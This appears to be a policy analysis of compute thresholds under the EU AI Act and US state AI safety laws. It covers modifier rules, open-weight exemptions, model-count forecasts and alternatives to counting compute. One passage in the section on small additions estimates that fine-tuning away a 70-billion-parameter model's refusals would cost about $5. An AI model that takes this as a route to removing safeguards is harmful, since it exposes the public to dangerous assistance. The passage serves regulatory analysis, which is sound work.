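| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
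| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Cooperate with the Commission and national authorities | Applies | Applies |
| Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft | Not required of any such model | Applies |

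The split exists because outsiders can already learn from a published model much of what the documentation would contain. They can't tell from the weights what text went into the model or whether the developer respected copyright, so the two duties about training data still apply.

Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research use or requires a company to buy a separate licence once it has a certain number of users. A developer also loses the exemption if people can use the model only on the developer's own website, surrounded by paid advertisements. The developer may still forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, provided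 the restriction is proportionate.

The exemption therefore has no effect on the count. An open-source model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a systemic-risk model, just as a closed one is. Crossing 10^25 changes more for an open-source developer, who takes on the systemic-risk duties and also becomes subject to the three duties the exemption had lifted.

### No exemption in the American states

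*California SB 53* (2025) makes no exception for open-weight models in its definitions or main duties. It defines "deploy" to include making a frontier model available to others for modification or copying, so publishing the weights counts as deployment, and the developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases them.

Some of California's duties fit open-weight models badly. A large developer's safety framework must cover the security of "unreleased model weights", a term that no longer applies once anyone can download them. A developer must report deaths or injuries that result from unauthorised modification of the weights, but an open licence authorises modification. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk involving one of "its frontier models", and it isn't clear whether a copy retrained by someone else still counts as the original developer's model.

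New York's final law follows California's on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that the law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. An open-weight model would seem to meet that condition as soon as somebody in the state downloads and runs it, even if its developer has never done business there. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a frontier model, which depends on computation and doesn't mention how the developer releases the model.

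### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, modifying an existing model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes a provider. The Commission considers a downstream modifier to be the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

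The threshold is relative because the same training data takes more compute to process on a larger model. If two models with 8 billion and 80 billion parameters are each trained on 15 trillion tokens, their training takes 7.2 × 10^23 and 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, by the architecture formula. A fixed threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover a fairly ordinary modification of the large model but miss a drastic modification of the small one. With a relative threshold, a modifier of either model reaches the threshold after training it on another 5 trillion tokens.

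This treats models of different sizes equally, as the Commission wanted, but the threshold for models of the same size varies with how much data they were originally trained on. If the 8-billion-parameter model had been trained on only 3 trillion tokens, anyone modifying it would reach the threshold after 1 trillion more. That may be defensible, since new data probably changes a lightly trained model more.

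If a modifier hasn't been told how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, it uses a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. These are normally the lowest values that a third of the original's computation could take, so a modifier that doesn't know the original figure faces a stricter test. If the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier that knows this can add up to 3 × 10^24 before reaching the threshold, while one that doesn't can add only about a ninetieth as much.

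A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, and the guidelines acknowledge that few may meet the criterion at present. An outsider who downloaded a model and repeated DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero (about a fifth of the pre-training compute) or Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B (about 1%) would not meet it.

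Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's website may not count as a modifier, because the Commission considers who controls the weights when deciding who modified a model. With open weights, the modifier clearly controls their own copy.

### A model over the line with nobody to report it

The one-third criterion determines who is a provider. A different part of the guidelines covers a model's total computation, in which the Commission includes the computation used to produce any existing weights the developer starts from. The two rules can give inconsistent results.

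Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company trains it with another 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the added compute is only 22% of the original, too little to make the company a provider under the indicative criterion. The original developer is a provider, but only of a model at 9 × 10^24, because the Commission treats later work as part of the same model only if the provider did it or had it done. Nobody therefore seems to have a duty to notify the Commission, even though the modified model meets the presumption. The guidelines don't discuss this case, so this is an inference from the two rules. If the original developer had done the same extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

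If the modifier couldn't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the fallback limit would apply. The modifier's 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be 60 times that limit, so it would be a provider. A developer that publishes a careful account of its training may therefore spare its modifiers duties they would otherwise have.

One way to close the gap is through the "significant change" test. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could decide that a smaller modification has changed the model's systemic risk. It could argue that, because the Act presumes high-impact capabilities only above 10^25 FLOP, anyone who takes a model past that threshold has changed its risk for legal purposes. But this would also catch a company that added 10^23 FLOP to a model at 9.95 × 10^24, a 1% change that may have altered almost nothing. A better test would be how the modification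 changed the model's abilities, although modifiers couldn't then be sure of their status from arithmetic alone.

Designation is a weaker answer. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But the duties still fall on a provider, so designating the modified model doesn't help until somebody counts as its provider. Designating the original model would burden its developer because of changes someone else made. The Commission's power to request a recall would also achieve little, because the developer can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

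A third possibility is to assign responsibility according to whose name is on the model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't state who is responsible for a modification below the one-third threshold. It interprets this to mean that the original provider stays responsible unless the modifier markets the result under its own name or trademark. That exception comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product rules, and would make the modifier responsible in most commercial cases. But it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider *only* if the change is significant.

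Leaving responsibility with the original provider works worst for open-weight models. Orrick advises providers to write contracts that oblige customers to report their modifications and submit to audits. A closed developer can do that, but an open-source one risks losing its exemption if it attaches such conditions, and it often won't know who has downloaded the model.

The exemption and the one-third criterion together also leave some commercial products without documentation. An open-source licence doesn't have to require that modified versions be distributed on the same terms. Without that requirement, a company could take an exempt model, add 20% more training, keep the new weights secret and sell access. The original developer doesn't have to produce technical documentation because its model is open, and the company doesn't have to because 20% is below one-third, so it isn't a provider.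 Nobody outside the company can inspect the modified model, even though the exemption was made because people could inspect the original.

If the original model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a company could modify it with another 3 × 10^25 FLOP and still be under a third of the original compute. That addition would cost about $37.5 million at the price Heim assumed in 2024, and it is three times the compute that would make a new model a systemic-risk one. A company that could not find out or estimate the original's compute would reach its limit at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

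### A chain of modifiers

Developers often build on open models that others have already modified. Suppose one developer trains a model using 6 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it, a second company trains it further with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the result, and a third adds another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to that.

| Step | FLOP added | Running total | Share of the model it started from | Share of the first model |
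| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First developer | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | | |
| Second company | 1.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% |
| Third company | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 | 31% | 40% |

The third company takes the total over 10^25. Whether it is a provider depends on which model is the "original", and the guidelines don't define that word for a chain of modifications. If the original is the model the company downloaded, the company added 31% and is not a provider. If the original is the first model in the chain, it added 40% and is a provider.

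The second reading fits the text better. By the Commission's test, the second company didn't change the model enough to become the provider of a new one. The third company therefore downloaded a version of the first developer's model, and that model is the natural "original". The other reading would also be easy to exploit. Ten companies in a row could each add 30% to the training compute of the model they received, raising the total from 6 × 10^24 to 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, without any of them becoming the provider of a new model.

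Measuring every step against the first model slows this down but doesn't stop it. If each of the ten companies added 1.8 × 10^24, or 30% of the first model, the total would still reach 2.4 × 10^25. A running total of all modifications since the last model that had a provider would work better. Whoever pushed that total above a third of that model's compute would become the next provider. In the example, the third company would bring the accumulated changes to 4.2 × 10^24, or 70% of the first model.

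Counting compute cumulatively would be a little unfair, since a company might exceed the limit with a tiny addition after others had brought the total close to it. Each company would also need to know what the earlier ones did. But a modifier needs to know that anyway if it wants to calculate the cumulative total, and its duties could cover only its own changes, as the Commission already allows when the original isn't a systemic-risk model.

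The same question arises when one company modifies a model repeatedly. Orrick notes that the guidelines leave open whether a modifier's successive rounds are added together, and recommends tracking them in case they are. They surely should be, because otherwise a company could avoid the criterion by splitting one training run into four and labeling each part a new version.

### Who answers for inherited computation in the states?

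The state laws have a gap too. In the first section's example, Alder released a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and Birch trained it further with another 4 × 10^25. California's definition of a frontier model counts operations from both the original run and later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", so the most natural reading is that the resulting model, at 1.2 × 10^26, is a frontier model.

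But California's definition of a frontier developer causes the same problem here as when two companies share a training run. Neither Alder nor Birch used more than 10^26 operations itself, so under California law there seems to be a frontier model but no frontier developer. New York's definition has the same wording, so the result is presumably the same.

Illinois's wider definition would cover Birch, which trained a frontier model. Read literally, it would also cover a student who downloads a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for an afternoon, because the student has trained the model and its total compute is above the threshold. The revenue test would exempt the student from the audits and the safety framework, but not from the disclosure duties. A court might well decide that "trains" requires more than an afternoon's work, but the definition doesn't set a minimum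 amount of training.

Under the EU's rules, Alder has systemic-risk duties even though its model is open, because the model's training compute is far above 10^25 FLOP. Birch is also a provider, because it added 50% to that compute.

California once considered a law with a separate threshold for modifiers. The California State Assembly's summary of what became SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, lists two ways a model could be covered from 2027. It could cost more than $100 million to train, or it could result from fine-tuning a covered model with more than an amount of computing power set by a new state agency. Such a fine-tuning rule counts only the computing power the modifier added, in absolute terms, so it would exempt the student and cover the company that added 3 × 10^25 to a very large model. It would not have covered Birch if Alder's model had cost too little to be covered,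 because it applied only to fine-tuning of models that were already covered.

### Leaving out what anyone can download

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes not counting computation inherited from open models, which would settle most of this. It would strictly count everything a developer does or buys, including the training of proprietary teacher models, but exempt open resources that the developer gets for free. In the example above, the company that added 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model at 9 × 10^24 would have a total of 2 × 10^24. Each company would count only its own work, so there would be no unreported systemic-risk model and no argument about chains.

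They give two reasons. Records of where open models and datasets came from are often inconsistent, so the total would be based on guesses. Open resources also provide what they call a "zero-effort capability floor". Anyone can download an open model and have its abilities, so a company that starts from one gains no advantage that would justify singling it out.

The argument about missing records is stronger for data than for weights. There may be no one who knows how a public dataset was made, but anyone with a model's weights can count its parameters, and developers often publish the number of training tokens. Estimates of training compute based on these numbers can still be far off. The Llama 3.2 1B card, for example, supports two totals that differ by a factor of ten. The EU's fallback values show that a law can allow for missing records without counting the compute as zero.

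The floor argument is better, and it shows that the modifier isn't to blame for the original model's abilities. But a threshold is meant to reflect how dangerous a model is, and the modified model may be more dangerous than a model with a small training total because it has the original's abilities as well as the new ones. Suppose the original can carry out half the steps of a dangerous task and the modification supplies the other half. The modifier did only a small part of the training, but nobody could do the whole task before the modification.

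California's SB 53 doesn't let developers use the floor argument when they assess risk. A developer can disregard information that is publicly available in similar form only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". So a developer can't dismiss its model's help with a weapon by pointing out that a free model gives the same help.

Casper and colleagues note that a developer could abuse their exclusion by publishing a half-finished model, downloading it again and starting the count from zero. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before it began work on the new model. Their definition of a developer includes companies in a formal partnership, so two partners couldn't get around this rule by having one publish the base model and the other finish it, though companies with only an informal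 understanding apparently could.

Most developers would lose too much by exploiting the exception, because they would have to publish their base model, which would give it to competitors, and then wait half a year. But a developer that publishes its base models anyway would lose nothing. It could release one at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, begin the next stage seven months later with 5 × 10^24, and report only the second figure for a model whose real total is 1.4 × 10^25.

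It would also be looser than the laws already in force. In the EU, a provider's later work on its own model counts as part of that model, whenever it happens, and the state laws count a developer's later modifications without a time limit. That seems right. A developer has the records of its own training runs, so poor record-keeping is no reason to exclude later modifications, however late they come.

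### How much can a small addition change?

The case for counting inherited computation is that people who modify a model can create new risks with little work. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that downstream developers can improve a model's capabilities or weaken its safety features, so rules that apply only to the original developer can fail. They raise the possibility of putting duties directly on the people who modify models. Casper and colleagues also think, without giving a figure, that modest further development can substantially alter a highly capable model. They mention this as a reason regulators may want special rules for someone who builds on an open model that was already above a threshold.

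O1-high does much better than GPT-4o on science questions, which Epoch AI attributes to less than 10% extra training computation together with longer thinking time. OpenAI made these changes to its own closed model. If another company did the same to an open model, the extra training would be far below the Commission's one-third criterion, although the change in capabilities would plainly be significant. The criterion is based on the assumption that a modification's effect is roughly proportional to its share of the computation, which holds much better for additional pre-training than for reinforcement learning.

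Weakening a model's safety features may take so little computation that no threshold could detect it. Suppose somebody can stop a model with 70 billion parameters from refusing dangerous requests by training it on 10 million tokens of examples. That takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP and would cost around $5 at the price used above. Counting the computation used to train the original model wouldn't identify this person, because anyone who made a harmless change to the same model would have about the same total. The vetoed California bill described the problem more directly. Its definition of a "post-training modification" had no minimum amount of computation and named the removal of safeguards as an example.

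How far open models trail closed ones also matters. A short lag makes modifications more worrying, since a modifier starts near the frontier, but it also strengthens the floor argument, because the modifier's starting abilities are considerable and available to everyone. With a long lag, a modifier is less likely to produce something new, so there is less reason to count the inherited computation.

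By a rough calculation, adding one third to an open model's original training computation makes up for a lag of only about five or six weeks behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that the training computation of frontier models had grown about fivefold a year, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold a year. If both rates hold, the frontier advances each year by the equivalent of a 15-fold increase in computation. An open model a year behind would need about 15 times its original computation to catch up by ordinary training. One that was three months behind would need about twice its original computation, so whoever closed the gap would have added about 100% and would be a provider under the Commission's one-third criterion.

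With ordinary training, then, a modifier could reach the frontier without meeting the criterion only if open models were already almost there. This calculation doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, because adding 10% more computation may improve a model far more than that share suggests. To catch such modifications, a regulator would have to compare the model's test results before and after. It could do so without anyone's cooperation if both the original and modified weights were public. If the modifier hadn't published its version, the regulator would need access to it.

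## How would wider counting change who is regulated?

Wider counting changes the status only of models just below a threshold. If a law starts to count synthetic data, a model at a hundredth of the threshold stays below it, and a model at three times the threshold was already above it. The effect therefore depends on how many models are just below each threshold and who developed them.

### How many models are above each threshold?

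Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. The list stops at about mid-2025, so the number is higher now. The 33 models came from twelve developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.

Epoch AI gives figures for 25 of the models, and only two are above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and gives a range that starts at half the threshold. The eight models without a figure include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more than two may have been above 10^26 even then.

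Many more models are above 10^23. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81, plus 86 that might be. By July 2025, Epoch AI's count had risen to 201, with 126 uncertain, according to the technology news site The Stack. Companies developed 71 of the 81 models in the 2024 count. Universities developed two alone and six with companies, and government institutions developed the other two.

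| Threshold | Models above it | Uncertain | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 FLOP | 201 | 126 | July 2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 22 | About mid-2025 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | At least 8 | About mid-2025 |

These counts are probably based on a fairly narrow definition of training compute. DataHub, which hosts a copy of Epoch AI's database, lists the computation used for synthetic data and distillation in a separate column.

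### How fast will the numbers grow?

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many models will be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It first estimates each year's largest training run from spending on chips, performance per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models will be distributed below the largest one roughly as they were from 2010 to 2024, and counts those above the threshold.

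| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The researchers lowered the spending in the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that the first versions would need an unreasonable amount of electricity.

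*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) instead estimates how much computing will be available for all AI work, then divides the training share among models of different sizes following trends from 2017 to 2023. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both are 90% intervals). This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, whose median count would reach about 118 by the end of 2028 if it grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030.

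Both forecasts are probably too low, because they rely on Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, which leaves out many smaller ones. In May 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23, but only 156 were notable. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built on it are a single entry. A law that treated large modifications as new models would cover more.

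### How many models could a wider rule add?

Doubling a model's total has the same effect on that model as halving the threshold. A wider rule could therefore add models that are below the threshold by no more than the factor by which it raises their totals. A factor of 1.3 is a little more than synthetic data added for phi-4 (about 25%). Counting rejected practice problems and discarded branches raised the total for Cedar, the hypothetical company in an earlier example, by a factor of about 1.6, so a factor of 2 represents a broad rule. A factor of 4 would usually require counting something as large as a teacher model's training.

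On Epoch AI's list, no model is within a factor of 1.3 below the 10^26 threshold. Four are within a factor of 2: GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, and, at exactly half the threshold, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Eleven are within a factor of 4.

There is no similar list of models just below 10^25 FLOP, but the number just above it gives a rough idea of how many there are. Six models are within a factor of 1.3 above the threshold, nine within a factor of 2 and 19 within a factor of 4. Small models are more common than large ones, so there are probably at least as many within the same factors below it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and would cross the threshold if a wider rule added 27% to that count.

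The evidence for the 10^23 threshold is older and thinner. Rahman and colleagues found "hundreds" of models above 10^22 in 2024. If that means at least 200, subtracting the 81 confirmed models above 10^23 leaves at least 119 between 10^22 and 10^23. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many models between 2 and 4 × 10^22 as between 4 and 8 × 10^22, about 14 of them would be within a factor of 1.3 below the threshold. The same assumption, applied to the forecast for the end of 2028, gives the last row of the table.

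| Threshold and date | How estimated | Within 1.3 times | Within 2 times | Within 4 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23, early 2024 | Even spread | 14 or more | 36 or more | 72 or more |
| 10^25, mid-2025 | Assumes as many below as above | 6 | 9 | 19 |
| 10^26, mid-2025 | Listed models | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 10^26, end of 2028 | Forecast, with an even spread | 7 to 18 | 17 to 48 | 35 to 95 |

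These numbers are rough. Epoch AI considers its most confident estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, and its speculative ones to within a factor of 30. When it tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, it got 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. The list is therefore better evidence of roughly how many models are near a threshold than of which ones they are.

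The table also assumes that a wider rule multiplies every model's total by the same factor. A real rule would raise the totals of models trained on generated data by a lot and those of other models by very little, so a rule that at most doubled any total would bring in fewer models than the "within 2 times" column suggests.

Still, the choice of counting rule will clearly matter more over time. In mid-2025, 10^26 was so close to the frontier that almost no models were just below it. By 2028 the largest models will probably be far above it and many others will be near it, so a counting rule that makes no difference when a law passes could affect dozens of models three years later.

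### What does a revenue test change?

Covering more models doesn't always mean regulating more companies. Of the eleven models within a factor of 4 below 10^26, four come from Anthropic and xAI, which each already had a model above the threshold. The other seven come from five developers: Google, Meta, OpenAI, ByteDance and Zhipu.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance all earn far more than $500 million a year, so they would also meet the revenue test in the American state laws. Zhipu, a Chinese start-up, probably earned less, so in California it would have only the lighter duties. Even a rule that quadrupled every total would have added only four large developers and one small one. The effect today is probably smaller, because the biggest companies have since trained larger models and are likely to be above 10^26 under any rule.

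A revenue test would matter more at the EU's threshold of 10^25, which doesn't have one. The six models just above that threshold came from Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu. Aramco and Huawei are very large companies, but the other three were start-ups that probably earned less than $500 million when they released the models. Similar start-ups probably have models just below the threshold, and without a revenue test, wider counting would give them the full systemic-risk duties.

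Most research and volunteer projects are further from the 10^25 threshold. The Marin project's planned total would have to quadruple to reach it, and Covenant-72B's would have to rise about 21-fold. Wider counting is more likely to affect universities at the 10^23 threshold, where the duties are lighter.

Cost is the main reason to worry about the start-ups. If the systemic-risk duties cost a developer $2 million per model, they would add 16% to the cost of a training run at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.6% at 10^26, at the chip price Heim assumed in 2024. A fixed cost would therefore burden the developers that wider counting would add much more than those at the frontier.

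According to Pistillo and colleagues, the California bill that became SB 1047 originally used only a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the legislature later added a second test, that the computing had to cost more than $100 million. At Heim's price, $100 million buys about 8 × 10^25 operations, so the cost test would have exempted nobody above the compute threshold. If the price halved, $100 million would buy 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and a developer using 1.2 × 10^26 would fall outside the law. A cost test therefore raises the effective threshold as chips get cheaper, without an amendment. But it doesn't adjust for better training methods, which let developers build equally capable models for less money.

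### Should the EU raise its threshold?

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. According to *AI Act Documents*, the experts who drafted its safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. The twelve developers on Epoch AI's list are within that range, but the number of models above 10^25 is growing fast. The AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If the unit didn't grow, the number of models forecast for the end of 2028 would be roughly three to eight per person.

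France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the news service MLex. The French company Mistral has two models on Epoch AI's list, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and both would fall below a threshold of 10^26. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, also supports revising the threshold, along with giving providers a way to rebut the presumption.

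The European Commission can change the threshold figure itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states that September on its plans. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April 2026. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

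In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Heim and his co-authors recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the Commission should aim to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced. These views are their own and not the Commission's.

They also propose that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year with technical experts to keep it up to date. The review would consider how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become. Another option, which could be combined with the reviews, is to set the threshold relative to the largest known training runs, for example at a tenth of the largest. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six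 of the 25 models with figures on the mid-2025 list are at or above that.

A moving threshold would limit the number of covered models much better than a single increase. In mid-2025, a tenfold increase would have cut the count from 33 models to perhaps a handful. By the end of 2028, on the forecast above, it would cut the count only by about half, from 103–306 to 45–148. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute would cover just 11 notable models a year in Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, and between 3 and 56 in its other scenarios. However, a developer's duties would then depend on a competitor's training run, which the competitor might keep secret.

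Heim and his co-authors acknowledge that the case for raising the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, while limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given level of capability are reasons to raise it.

At the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP to train in late 2023 needs only about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. A threshold meant to keep covering models as capable as those of 2023 would have to drop to that level, while one meant to cover only the frontier would be at 5 × 10^25 or higher, more than 100 times as much. No counting rule can reconcile these two aims, because the choice of what to include usually changes a total by much less than that.

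### Raising the threshold while counting more

A regulator could widen the count and raise the threshold together to keep the number of covered models the same. This would still change which models the law covers, because developers use synthetic data, discarded branches and teacher models in very different proportions.

Suppose four companies each have one model. The narrow total includes only the compute used to train the model itself, and the wide total adds everything else. Both are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

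| Company | Narrow total | Wide total | Narrow rule with threshold of 1 | Wide rule with threshold of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elm | 3 | 3.5 | Covered | Covered |
| Hazel | 1.8 | 1.9 | Covered | Not covered |
| Rowan | 0.8 | 2.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| Willow | 0.5 | 0.7 | Not covered | Not covered |

Each rule covers two models, but the wide rule replaces Hazel, which was trained conventionally, with Rowan, whose data took twice as much computation to generate as to train on. If every company's total had doubled, the regulated group would have stayed the same.

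This is an improvement if Rowan's generated data made its model more capable than Hazel's. It may have, since a developer is unlikely to put that much into generating data that didn't help, but we can't tell from the totals alone. A government that raised the threshold to help its own companies could also end up harming any that work like Rowan.

A large increase in the threshold would outweigh most changes to the counting rule. If the EU had raised its threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025 and a wider rule had doubled every total, six of the 25 models with compute figures would have reached it. Even if the rule had quadrupled every total, 13 would have.

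### Alternatives to counting more

The simplest alternative is to lower the threshold and keep the count narrow. If undercounted inputs typically add 30%, a threshold of 7.7 × 10^24 on training alone would cover about as many models as a threshold of 10^25 on the wider total, and nobody would have to estimate the computation behind a dataset. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether they meet the 10^23 criterion, which counts only parameter updates. But a lower threshold treats a model that used no synthetic data as though it had used the typical amount. It would cover Qwen-2.5 72B regardless of how much synthetic data its developer generated, and would still miss Cedar's model, whose training took 7 × 10^24.

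The EU can count broadly because its threshold is already a *rebuttable presumption*, so a provider unfairly caught by a wide total can contest its status. But each challenge takes staff time to assess, and wider counting would produce more challenges just as the number of models is growing. Companies with good lawyers would also be more likely to succeed. The presumption also doesn't cover dangerous models below the threshold, whose providers have no reason to raise the question of their status.

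*Case-by-case designation* lets the Commission designate models below the 10^25 threshold. This suits a small model distilled from a very large teacher, because nobody has to count the teacher's computation. But the Commission needs to know that the small model exists, and a developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify it. Designation will therefore tend to come after release, when people have already downloaded an open-weight model. Designation also makes the law less predictable for developers.

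*Capability tests* measure what lawmakers care about more directly than any total, and they reflect the effects of synthetic data, distillation and better methods without anyone having to count them. The AI Office can already evaluate a model itself when a provider's information isn't enough, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a law that relied on tests alone would impose no duties during training. A developer could also deliberately lower its model's scores. Regulators can at least use compute to choose which models to test, the role Pistillo and colleagues give it. Even with good tests, researchers still don't understand well how capabilities relate to systemic risk, as Heim and his co-authors note.

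The last alternative is to *regulate large developers instead of models*. A company above a certain size would have to manage the risks of all its AI development, so nobody would need to decide which of its five models a batch of synthetic data belongs to, or whether a discarded branch was research. The revenue tests in the state laws are a partial version of this, because they apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model. If the laws dropped the model threshold, revenue alone would determine who is regulated, and revenue is a poor measure of a new laboratory's size. The law would exempt a start-up with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell, but cover a supermarket chain that fine-tunes a chatbot. Spending on AI research would be a better measure because it would cover the start-up and exempt the supermarket. But a small company that modified a powerful open-weight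 model would still be outside the law, even if the modified model was very dangerous.
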